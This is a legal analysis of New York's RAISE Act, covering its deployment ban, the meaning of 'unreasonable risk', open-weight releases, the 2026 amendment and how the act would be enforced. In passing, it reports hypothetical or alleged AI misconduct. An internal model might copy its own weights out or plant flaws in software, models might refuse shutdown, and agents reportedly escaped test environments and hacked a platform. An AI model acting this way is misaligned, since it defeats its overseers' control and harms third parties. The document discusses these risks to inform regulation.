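Section 1421(2) of the New York State Senate's June text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban covered a company's private use of a model as well as releases to the public. A company could violate it before any harm occurred, even if the company thought the risk acceptable. The bill did not define "unreasonable", so a court would probably have weighed the likelihood and size of the harm against the burden of reducing the risk, as courts do in negligence cases.

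### Using a model counted as deploying it

The June text defines "deploy" as using a frontier model, or making it foreseeably available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A lab therefore deploys an unreleased model as soon as its staff use it for ordinary work, such as writing the company's software.

Several readers overlooked the first half of that definition. Zvi Mowshowitz explained deploying as giving a third party access, and MultiState summarized the ban as one on "releasing" a model. Labenz assumed the same when he interviewed Bores on The Cognitive Revolution. Bores corrected him, saying the bill covered internal use because he thought more of the risk was now coming from it. They were discussing the March version, but the June text keeps the wording Bores relied on.

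Labenz worried that a company might give only its own researchers a version of its model with few guardrails and let that version run AI experiments. People outside the company could not misuse it, but it might copy its own weights to an outside server or plant flaws in software that the company later sold. When a member asked during the Assembly debate what problems the bill would prevent, Bores mentioned bioterrorism and models that refuse to be shut down.

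The ban concerned the risk that deploying a model ("doing so") would create, so it applied separately to each way of deploying it. For example, the law might have let a company give fifty vetted engineers access to a model that it could not offer to the public.

### Building the next model

The definition of "deploy" excluded training or developing the frontier model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law.

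The exception for evaluation covered "other frontier models", but the exception for development did not. A lab could therefore use model A to grade model B's safety tests without deploying A. If it used A to write B's training code, however, it was deploying A on the plain wording, because it was using A to develop a different model. Courts often presume that a legislature that includes words in one phrase and omits them from a neighboring one did so on purpose. Distillation would raise the same problem, since a lab that used an unreleased flagship model to write training answers for a smaller one would be using the flagship to develop another model.

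Bores described the exception more loosely on the podcast, as covering testing, development and evaluation in general. A court that gave weight to his account might exempt work on a successor model. But Labenz's example of a risky internal use was AI research, and exempting all of it would remove much of the coverage Bores said he wanted. The narrower reading seems better, though the drafters may not have noticed the difference between the two readings.

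If that reading is right, a lab needed a published safety plan and appropriate safeguards before it used a finished model to help build the next one. It had to stop using the model this way only if the risk was unreasonable.

The legislature also loosened the ban's exceptions before the vote. In the State Senate's March version, the exceptions applied only "as reasonably necessary" for training, evaluation or legal compliance, while the June text exempts any evaluation, even a careless one. For example, if a lab gave a model an open internet connection to test its hacking skills when a closed network would have been enough, the Attorney General could have argued under the March version that the connection went beyond what the test needed, so the ban applied.

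The June text dropped the March print's waiver for requirements that strictly conflicted with a federal contract. The ban would therefore have applied to a model that a lab supplied to a federal agency, unless federal law overrode the ban.

The table compares the June definition with the narrower one in the New York State Assembly's text of the 2026 amendment.

| What the developer does | June text | Amended act |
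|---|---|---|
| Sells access to the model through a chatbot | Deploys it | Deploys it |
| Publishes the weights | Deploys it | Deploys it |
| Has staff use it to write company software | Deploys it | Does not deploy it |
| Uses it to build its successor | Probably deploys it | Does not deploy it |
| Uses it to grade another frontier model's safety tests | Does not deploy it | Does not deploy it |
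| Lets outside experts test it | Does not deploy it | Does not deploy it |

The amended act requires large frontier developers to document and report the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, but no provision forbids that use. Each developer's framework must describe how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the new state office a summary of any assessments of these risks every three months, or on another agreed schedule. The office can pass a worrying summary to other agencies.

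### The ban and the duty to install safeguards

A separate clause, section 1421(1)(e), required a developer to implement "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. A developer that released a dangerous model without safeguards would have violated both this clause and the deployment ban.

The difference matters when the best available safeguards are not enough. A lab might install every known filter and monitoring tool and find that its model still gives novices dangerous help. It could argue that its safeguards were appropriate because nothing better existed. The ban would still have stopped it from releasing the model until it found a better safeguard, removed the dangerous ability or limited access to people it could trust.

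The developer had to put safeguards in place before deployment, but the ban applied for as long as the developer kept using the model or offering it to others. If someone published a way around the model's filters six months after release, the developer might have had to repair or withdraw the model, even though its safeguards had been appropriate at launch.

A developer could have violated the ban even while following its own safety plan, because the June text has no clause that treats writing and following a plan as compliance. A disaster would not by itself have proved a violation, since a developer could reasonably have accepted a one-in-a-million risk and been unlucky.

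### Who decided whether the risk was unreasonable?

The June text banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk, whether or not the developer thought it would. MultiState's summary says the ban applied to a model "that the developer determines would create" such a risk, but those words are not in the June text. Under that wording, a careless developer could have complied by never reaching a conclusion. Under the actual wording, the Attorney General could have sued a developer that sincerely believed its model was safe. A developer that released a model against its own staff's advice would not have violated the ban if the staff were wrong about the risk.

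Bores may have encouraged the confusion. He told Labenz that companies were "largely grading their own tests", and compared the ban to expecting tobacco companies to act once they know that smoking causes lung cancer. This is a fair description of practice, since the developer runs the tests and makes the first decision, and its own alarming results would be the best evidence against it. But when Labenz asked how a company could know whether it was complying, Bores pointed to the reasonable-person standard. That standard is objective, because a court compares the developer's conduct with what a sensible developer would have done in the same position.

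Labenz asked how thoroughly a company has to test its model. Evaluators build software around a model, called scaffolding, to find out what it can do, and they can rarely rule out that better scaffolding would reveal more. A company could run a weak test, find nothing and declare the risk reasonable. Bores called his own answer "totally unsatisfying", but said a more exact rule would go out of date because good practice might change within six months. In court, a developer would probably have had to show that it tested about as thoroughly as its more careful competitors, and more thoroughly if early results were worrying.

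### What "unreasonable risk" means elsewhere in law

The best-known account of unreasonable risk comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

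B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours. New York's highest court uses similar factors without putting them in a formula. In *Basso v. Miller* (1976), it held that a landowner must act reasonably in light of the likelihood of injury, its seriousness and the burden of avoiding the risk.

New York's product-liability law also considers a product's usefulness. *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983) concerned a circular saw whose guard left part of the blade exposed. The court held that a design is defective if a reasonable person who knew of the flaw would conclude that the product's usefulness did not outweigh the risk of selling it in that form. Jurors consider whether a safer design was available that would still work and sell at a reasonable price. Under this test, a frontier model's benefits to users would count as well as the developer's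 profits.

The *Voss* test treats the maker as if it knew of the flaw, whereas negligence law judges people by what they could have known at the time. The difference would matter if a model turned out to have a dangerous ability that no test available at launch could have revealed. The words "would create" could cover such a danger. Negligence seems the better guide, because the ban governed a decision made in advance and Bores explained it by reference to a reasonable person, but the text does not rule out the stricter *Voss* reading.

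Congress has also used "unreasonable risk" in safety statutes, with different results. In *Southland Mower v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980), a case about lawn mowers, a federal appeals court read the phrase as requiring the severity and likelihood of injuries to be weighed against the burden on manufacturers and consumers. The federal pesticide law likewise directs regulators to consider economic and social costs and benefits.

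In 1991, a federal appeals court threw out most of a national asbestos ban issued under the Toxic Substances Control Act, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly considered less burdensome rules. Congress amended the Act in 2016, and the agency must now decide whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable without considering costs. A risk that is too large therefore counts as unreasonable under the Act even if it would be expensive to remove.

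A court would probably have balanced costs against risks, because the June text lacks the express words that Congress used to exclude costs. Supporters of a strict ban could have argued that costs should not count in New York either, because no amount of revenue seems a good reason to risk a pandemic.

### The balancing in numbers: an illustration

The June text gives no formula for the balancing, and a court could decide a case without assigning numbers. Invented figures still help show how it works.

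Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people in the year after its release. When US agencies assess safety rules, they value preventing one death at roughly $13 million. On that basis the attack would cost $13 billion, and the expected loss is

0.001 × $13 billion = $13 million.

A filter that blocks dangerous requests would cost $5 million and cut the expected loss by 80%, from $13 million to $2.6 million. Releasing the model without the filter would be unreasonable, because the filter would prevent $10.4 million of expected loss, about twice its cost. If keeping the model off the market for the year would cost the developer and its users $200 million, releasing it with the filter would be reasonable, because the remaining expected loss is much smaller.

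The table changes only the probability, by a factor of 100 in each direction.

| Chance of the attack | Expected loss without the filter | Loss the filter prevents | Loss that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $130,000 | $104,000 | $26,000 | Release is reasonable without the filter |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 million | $10.4 million | $2.6 million | Release is reasonable only with the filter |
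| 1 in 10 | $1.3 billion | $1.04 billion | $260 million | Release is unreasonable even with the filter |

At 1 in 10, the developer could install the filter and arguably satisfy the separate duty to implement safeguards, but still be forbidden to deploy the model.

Two competent teams could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the chance of an attack that has never happened. Labenz told Bores that it was very hard to give an assurance with 99.999% confidence ("5 nines") about anything these models do. The top row of the table requires that much confidence. The Attorney General would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, so this much uncertainty would probably have helped the developer in all but clear cases.

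The answer depends just as much on the size of the disaster. Labenz pointed out that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $13 million per death, the expected loss is $1.3 billion, so releasing the model would be unreasonable at the same probability that made the filter unnecessary in the table. The bill's threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries was only a minimum, and a court would presumably have considered how much worse the harm could be.

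### Was the comparison with no release or with existing models?

When a developer releases a model, criminals may already have others that are nearly as good. Suppose an attacker's chance of success in a given year is 0.5% with existing models and 0.6% with the new one. The June text does not specify whether the developer is responsible for the full 0.6% or only for the additional 0.1 percentage points.

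The word "create" favors counting only the risk that a deployment adds, since a deployment does not create a risk that would exist without it. This reading is also sensible policy in a single case, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is free to download.

But every developer can make the same argument. If ten labs in turn each add 0.1 percentage points to the attacker's chance, it rises from 0.5% to 1.5%, even though each lab's own addition was small. If one lab unlawfully published a dangerous model, its rivals could also defend their own releases by citing that model as the new baseline, though a court might refuse to let one violation excuse the next.

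A developer would have had a weaker case if it relied on other companies' practices rather than their models. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. He reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. By that reasoning, a lab could not justify leaving out a cheap filter by showing that its competitors left it out too.

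The amended act partly settles the question by letting a developer cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot.

### Open-weight models

The AI Alliance argued that developers cannot control what others do with published weights, and warned that the bill would probably amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York.

The ban treated open and closed releases alike, but the same model is riskier when anyone can download its weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious users and close accounts. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so it has to judge the risk correctly before release.

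In the illustration above, a filter reduced the expected loss from $13 million to $2.6 million. If the developer published the weights and every attacker removed the filter, the expected loss would return to $13 million, which is $10.4 million more than with a closed release. The benefit to the many startups and researchers who would use the model for free could easily justify that increase. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 10, publishing the weights would add more than $1 billion of expected loss, and few models would be useful enough to justify that. So the ban would have stopped some open releases while still allowing a closed release of the same model, but it would not have ruled out all large open models.

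Bores defended this result by asking whether there is any information or capability that nobody should make public. He said most people would agree that detailed help with powerful bioweapons qualifies, and that the bill only required companies to set their own limit. But a company that set its limit too high could still violate the ban, because the standard was objective.

He also said in spring 2025 that, as far as he could tell, no company's products had reached the level of danger the bill addressed. Labenz expected that to change quickly, and said that in 2026 Meta might train a new Llama model, lack convincing evidence that it was safe and have to keep it private. Bores replied that companies would make such decisions anyway when the risk was on a societal scale.

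Labenz hoped the bill would instead push developers of open models to invest in new protections, such as removing knowledge of virology from the version they release. Users could not switch this protection off the way they can a filter, though someone with enough skill and data might restore the knowledge.

The June text defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification, which further weakens Encode's point that the bill had no provisions about "derivative" models. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights would have had to consider how others were likely to modify it.

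### Was the standard too vague?

*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, objects that the bill gives no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for an unreasonable risk, and that this leaves nearly every important decision to the Attorney General. The article is right that the bill has no probability threshold, but it gets several other provisions wrong. For example, it describes a requirement for independent reviews that the legislature had removed, and it gives the injury threshold as 100 million people instead of 100. It also quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported regulation, who found some of the bill's key definitions "overly broad/unclear".

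Encode answers that phrases like "unreasonable risk" are "well understood in existing law" and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. The Reason Foundation also overstates the Attorney General's power. Under the June text, the Attorney General could only have chosen whom to sue, and a court would have decided what the law required. No agency could have written rules under that text, whereas the amended act includes a section on rulemaking.

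A constitutional challenge to the ban for vagueness would probably have failed. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld a criminal antitrust law that punished "undue" restraints of trade. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a person's fate under the law often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones.

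Encode's answer is still incomplete, because a developer could not have learned from a familiar phrase what evidence was enough. Courts know how to balance risks against costs, but they normally do it after an accident, when they can see what went wrong, or with statistics on thousands of similar products. An agency setting a lawn-mower standard, for example, can count lawn-mower injuries. The Attorney General might have had to prove that an unprecedented disaster was too likely before it happened, using tests whose reliability experts dispute.

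The legislature could have set a numerical limit on risk instead of a standard of reasonableness. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can work toward that figure because they can measure how often parts fail. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a chatbot will help someone cause an epidemic, so under a numerical limit, people would have argued about how to estimate the probability instead of what is reasonable.

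In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz asked why a plane crash with 87 deaths would not count as critical harm when one with 110 might. Bores answered that existing law dealt with liability after an event, that choosing any number means drawing a line, and that developers needed to plan only for extreme cases, not for every potential use of their models. The exact number would rarely have mattered for the ban, because a model that could help bring down a plane with 87 people aboard could probably help bring down a larger one.

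Bores told Labenz that he had received about as many requests for more specific rules as for less government instruction, and took this as a sign that the balance was about right. The even split may only show that different people disliked different parts of the bill. It might have been better to keep the general standard and let an expert office publish examples of safeguards that would satisfy it. Developers would have had more certainty, and the office could have updated the examples without a new law.

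### California's two bills

The New York ban closely resembles one in SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed and Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. Like New York's ban, it would have applied to internal use.

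SB 1047 was stricter than the RAISE Act in some respects. Its ban expressly covered derivative models, including some that other people had fine-tuned, and developers had to have a way to shut a model down before they started training it. But it was more lenient about public information, because it did not count harm from information that ordinary people could reasonably get from sources other than covered models. The June text of the RAISE Act had no such exclusion, so developers would have had to argue that the risk of such harm was not "unreasonable".

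SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has no release ban. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model. If a developer accurately discloses a serious risk and follows its framework, SB 53 does not prevent the release.

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, compared their bill to "California's new law" and presented that law as proof that safeguards for advanced AI were possible. The comparison was fair for safety plans and incident reports, but it left out their bill's deployment ban, the largest difference between the two. Emphasizing the similarities may have been good tactics while they were trying to persuade Hochul to sign.

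### How the amended act removed the ban

The New York State Assembly's text of the amendment repeals the entire original article. The replacement does not ban deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it imposes no general duty to install safeguards against such a risk.

It does add one restriction on deployment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This is a registration requirement and doesn't depend on how dangerous the model is.

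The nearest substitute for the ban is the duty of large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework rules out releasing any model that can help a novice make a pathogen, releasing one would violate the act. But the company chooses the limit and can relax it if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The June text would have let the Attorney General challenge the limit itself.

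The most likely explanation for the change is Hochul's demand for SB 53's text. When she signed the June text, she said the law built on California's framework and created a common benchmark for the leading technology states, and a ban that only New York had would not have fit that aim. The findings at the start of the amendment do not explain the change. In them, the legislature emphasizes standardized disclosure and timely reporting, and states its intent to "create more transparency". It also mentions developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, which resembles the reasoning behind the ban, but no duty in the new article directly requires that care.

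In spring 2025, Labenz had suggested a similar way to soften the bill, asking Bores whether New York could require the safety plan but do less to enforce what was reasonable. Bores resisted, saying the bill already reflected many compromises. He called standards for the plan, third-party audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports the four essential parts, and separately defended the ban as a modest addition. Of the provisions he defended, only the published plan and the incident reports remain. The legislature removed the audits and the whistleblower section before the vote, and the 2026 amendment removed the ban.

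## How would the Attorney General have enforced the act?

The Attorney General would have had to sue the developer in state court and prove that it had violated section 1421, which contains the act's duties, but would not have had to prove that anyone had been hurt. If the state won, the court could have fined the developer, ordered it to stop deploying a model, or declared that it had broken the law. The New York State Senate's June text covers enforcement in only a few lines, so most of the procedure would have come from New York's general law.

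Suppose a lab promises in its published safety plan that outside biologists will test each model for four weeks before release. An engineer tells the Attorney General's office that the tests on the newest model lasted three days, and that the biologists found the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The model has been on sale for a month, and nobody has misused it.

### What the state would have known at the start

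The Attorney General would already have had the lab's redacted plan and any incident reports. The lab might not have filed a report about this model, because the June text does not list an alarming test result as a safety incident. The state would therefore have depended on the engineer. The legislature had removed the March print's protections for such employees, but they could still contact the state. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that in September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James's office publicized a portal for tech workers who know of dangerous and possibly illegal AI development.

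Jack Clark of Anthropic raised the opposite concern in June 2025, saying that the broad definition of a safety incident and the 72-hour deadline could lead to "unnecessary over-reporting" that distracts from serious events. Bores replied that financial firms have the same deadline for cyber incidents and that the first report need only be short. His reply addresses the burden on labs better than the risk of distraction, since the June text gave the Attorney General no extra money or staff to read the reports.

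The lab would have had to show the Attorney General its plan on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires. That version might reveal, for example, that the four-week promise had an exception for urgent releases.

No clause required the lab to hand over its test records, though it had to keep them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The lab had to record only tests used in an assessment that the act or its own plan required, so an engineer's informal experiment might have left no record.

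### Subpoenas and evidence

The June text gives the Attorney General no subpoena power, but the Attorney General could probably have used the state's Executive Law. Section 63(12) lets the Attorney General sue over repeated or persistent illegality in business and subpoena documents and witnesses in connection with those suits. Conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so the release of a popular chatbot would probably qualify. A model that a lab used only internally would be a harder case. Section 63(8) also allows public safety inquiries with subpoena power, but only with the governor's approval.

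A lab could have asked a judge to cancel a subpoena from the Attorney General. In *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), a dispute over an antitrust investigation, New York's highest court required the Attorney General to show legal authority, relevance and some factual basis for the inquiry. A detailed tip from an engineer would probably have been enough of a factual basis.

After suing, the state could have used the ordinary tools of civil litigation, such as questioning the lab's staff under oath and demanding internal messages. New York's rules also let a party inspect and test objects relevant to the case, so the state could have asked to have its own experts test the model. The judge could have kept trade secrets and instructions for making pathogens out of the public file. If the lab had destroyed test records that the act required it to keep, the court could have inferred that those records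 would have hurt the lab's case.

### Who had to prove what

The June text does not assign the burden of proof. In a New York civil case, the party that sues normally has to prove that its claim is more likely true than not. The Attorney General would therefore have had to prove that the lab was a large developer, that the model was a frontier model and that the lab had violated a particular duty.

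Under this standard, the Attorney General could win even if a disaster was unlikely. Suppose both sides accept that releasing the model would be unreasonable if it had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling a mass killing. The state's expert estimates the chance at 1 in 100, and the lab's expert estimates it at 1 in 10,000. The Attorney General wins if the judge thinks the true figure is probably above 1 in 1,000, but loses if the judge finds the experts equally convincing.

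Some violations would have been much easier to prove than others. A court could check the dates to see whether a lab had reported an incident within 72 hours, and the lab's website to see whether it had published a plan. In the invented case, the simplest claim is that the lab did not implement its plan, which promised four weeks when the lab spent three days. The June text did not expressly require a lab to comply with its plan, so the lab could answer that it had implemented the plan and broken it only once. The Attorney General would probably have added claims that the safeguards were inadequate and that the release itself created an unreasonable risk.

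The judge, or a jury on any claim that carried the right to a jury trial, would have decided those questions without deferring to the Attorney General's opinion that a model was too dangerous. If an agency had banned the model instead, a New York court reviewing the ban would normally have asked only whether the agency had acted lawfully and rationally.

### What a court could order

**Declaratory relief** is a court ruling on what the law requires that doesn't order anyone to pay or do anything. The Attorney General might have sought a ruling on whether a lab was deploying a finished model by using it to help build the next one. With no agency to write rules, such a ruling could have been useful to other developers too.

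The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys an injunction can be held in contempt and punished. The court could have ordered a lab to finish its tests, add a filter, restrict the model to vetted users or withdraw it. The order could also have covered the lab's internal use of the model, because the act counted that as deployment.

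An injunction that took a chatbot offline could easily have cost the lab more than the largest fine. If the chatbot earned $10 million a day, a month offline would cost the lab $300 million in revenue, thirty times the maximum fine for a first violation. Customers might also switch permanently to a competitor. An injunction could also prevent harm instead of punishing the lab after a release.

A full trial could take years, so the Attorney General would probably have asked for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case ends. New York courts usually require the party seeking one to show that it is likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships favors granting it. They have often excused the state from proving irreparable harm when a statute authorizes the injunction. A judge might still have hesitated to rely on disputed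 tests to shut off a model that hospitals and thousands of businesses used. An order restricting only the model's answers about pathogens would have been easier to get.

An injunction would have achieved much less once people had downloaded an open model, so it mattered whether the Attorney General could sue before the release. The June text allowed an injunction "for a violation", and a planned release did not yet violate the ban. New York's law on deceptive business practices lets the Attorney General sue someone who "is about to" break it, but the June text omitted those words. The Attorney General might have relied on an earlier violation, such as dangerous internal use, or argued that a court's general powers cover threatened violations. The Attorney General could have sued before a model caused any harm, but the text did not clearly allow a suit before any deployment.

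### Remedies the act left out

Private citizens could not sue under the act, and its fines would have gone to the state instead of to victims. A family that lost someone in an attack would have had to sue under existing law, such as negligence or product liability, and section 1423 preserved their right to do so. The lab's plan and test records could have been valuable evidence, though the family would have had to get any unpublished parts through the court.

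The Attorney General might also have recovered money for some victims under section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which provides for restitution and damages. That law suits people who lost savings to fraud better than people who were injured.

The March print gave individuals one remedy. Employees punished by their employer for raising concerns could have asked a court for temporary protection, and any penalty the employer paid for the retaliation would have gone to them. Lawmakers later removed this remedy along with the rest of the whistleblower section.

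Developers also lacked some familiar protections. No agency could issue binding guidance, and the act had no safe harbor to protect companies from penalties if they followed specified steps.

The legislature dropped two March provisions on who would ultimately pay. One, in the New York State Senate's March version of the bill, would have voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability under the act to its users. Without that clause, the state could still have sued the developer whatever the contract said, but the developer could have tried to make a business customer reimburse it. A court might still have refused to enforce such a term as contrary to public policy.

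The other dropped provision covered cases such as a lab putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing and cannot pay its fine. The March print required courts to hold related companies liable together if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, and if the structure would otherwise frustrate recovery. Under the June text, the Attorney General would have had to rely on New York's ordinary rule, which generally requires proof that the parent completely dominated the subsidiary and used that control to commit a fraud or wrong. The definition of "person", which includes a group acting in concert, might have helped the Attorney General. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* still describes the act as containing both dropped provisions.

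### Should developers have had a chance to fix violations?

The text passed in June 2025 does not give companies a *right to cure*, a period after a warning in which they can correct a violation and avoid a penalty. Texas's AI law, enacted the same month, gives them 60 days.

Clark objected that if the state found a deficiency in a lab's safety plan, it was unclear whether the lab would get a chance to correct it before enforcement began. Bores replied that combining Attorney General enforcement with a right to cure would be "effectively toothless", could lead to uneven enforcement, and seemed a bad idea given the stakes.

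Both arguments had merit, but for different duties. A short cure period would have done the public little harm if a plan omitted a required topic. Such an omission is easy to fix, and a developer trying to comply with words like "appropriately" could make it by mistake. For a dangerous release, however, a cure period would have been useless or even harmful. A lab could have deployed the model, waited for a warning and withdrawn it without penalty. If the lab had published the weights, it could not have cured the violation at all.

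The lack of a cure period would not have forced the Attorney General to sue at once. Prosecutors often negotiate first, and the June text based the fine on the severity of the violation, so a lab that promptly corrected a minor omission could have expected leniency. But the lab would have had no legal right to leniency, which was Clark's concern. A cure period limited to defects in documents would probably have been the best answer to both men.

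### Other laws and other people's responsibility

The June text let a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. For example, a developer could blame a customer who had switched off a filter. But the clause did not guarantee that the argument would succeed, and it would have done little for a developer accused of creating a risk before anyone was harmed. It was also badly drafted, because it said that nothing "in this subdivision" prevented the argument, but the subdivision contained only this clause. The amended act corrects the phrase to "in this article".

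The act also left other laws in place, and lawsuits in 2026 show what states might seek under such laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026) reported that the state later asked for a temporary injunction against building new models without independent guardrails. Eight other states have sued the company under consumer-protection laws, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that they also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

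On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to halt frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows injunctions against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices they call unlawful, including building superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks. No court had ruled on the suit by November 13.

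The June text could not have supported this suit because it gave nonprofits no right to sue and its ban covered deploying a model, not training one. California's law allows private suits, but only by someone who has lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The nonprofits may benefit from *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to respond to a practice that threatens its mission.

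The Attorney General would also have needed different evidence, showing that deploying a particular model created the risk. Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That would have been weak evidence on its own in New York. The complaint also alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform, which is closer to what a New York court would have needed. It alleges that OpenAI did not discover this until days later, but the late discovery would not by itself have broken the 72-hour reporting rule, because that deadline ran only from when the developer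 had evidence of an incident.

The New York Attorney General would have had a statute that expressly banned dangerous deployments, whereas the nonprofits have to persuade a court that a general law on business practices forbids developing a whole class of technology.

### The new office in the Department of Financial Services

The amended act divides enforcement between the Attorney General and a new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine quotes Governor Hochul's objection that the June text "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". DIGIT can now write rules that supply some of the missing detail.

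Under the New York State Assembly's text, the office can impose penalties only for failing to register, submitting false registration information or not paying a share of the office's costs. The penalty for the first two is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless describes the department's enforcement authority as broad.

The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The act no longer authorizes injunctions in these cases, only fines. But it preserves remedies under existing law, so the Attorney General might still seek an injunction under the Executive Law for repeated violations.

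DIGIT must consider passing incident reports to the Attorney General "as appropriate", but it does not have to pass them on, so the engineer's tip in the invented case would matter even more. The public cannot obtain the reports through the state's public-records law, as Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) points out. The June text had no such exemption, though general exceptions for trade secrets and investigations might have covered parts of a report. From 2028, DIGIT must publish anonymized totals and recommend changes to the act.

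The amended act includes a limited safe harbor. DIGIT can designate a federal reporting standard at least as strict as New York's, and a developer that opts into that standard and meets it satisfies the state's incident-reporting duty.

Both offices were still hiring in late 2026. In September, Hochul announced Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, as DIGIT's deputy director and first full-time employee. EconoTimes reported that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10 and that James announced a unit to pursue violations of the act a week later. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that the unit also enforces laws on chatbots, children's safety and intimate images, so it will spend only part of its time on frontier developers.

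The federal government may try to stop New York from enforcing the act. StateScoop describes President Trump's December 2025 executive order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, and Spangler, more cautiously, as creating a task force to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so unless a court or Congress intervenes, New York can begin enforcing the amended act on January 1, 2027.

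## How large were the fines, and would they have deterred violations?

A court could have fined a large developer up to $10 million for its first violation of section 1421 and up to $30 million for any later one. The New York State Senate's June text required the fine to reflect the severity of the violation, which the March print did not. The June text set no minimum, so Davis Wright Tremaine's description of the fines as "starting at" $10 million makes the act sound much harsher than it was.

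The maximum fines look high next to those in the state's ordinary consumer law. New York State's *Section 350-D Civil penalty* (2023) caps the fine for deceiving customers at $5,000 per violation. But the Attorney General can seek a small fine for each of a large number of sales. In *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc* (2003), the state sued the maker of McAfee software over a notice that barred customers from publishing reviews without permission. The law then allowed $500 per violation, and the Attorney General asked for 50 cents per copy sold. Judge Marilyn Shafer ordered the company to count its sales before she decided on any fine. The June text does not specify how a court should count violations.

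### How many violations are there in one bad release?

In the earlier example, a lab cut four weeks of promised testing to three days and has now sold the model for a month. The Attorney General would probably accuse it of breaking three duties, concerning its plan, its safeguards and the release. Its maximum fine would depend on how violations are counted.

| Method of counting | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
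| The release is one violation | $10 million |
| Each of the three broken duties is a violation, but the higher ceiling applies only after an earlier judgment | $30 million |
| Each broken duty is a violation, and the second and third are "subsequent" | $70 million |
| Each of 30 days on sale is a violation | $880 million |

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, has long resisted multiplying penalties. In *Griffin v. Interurban Street Railway Company* (1905), a plaintiff had won four penalties from a streetcar company that refused to give transfers. The statute set a penalty "for every refusal", but the court allowed only one because the legislature had not made it unmistakably clear that penalties should multiply. The court quoted an earlier judge, who justified this rule by saying that a company should get a chance to stop before the penalties mount up.

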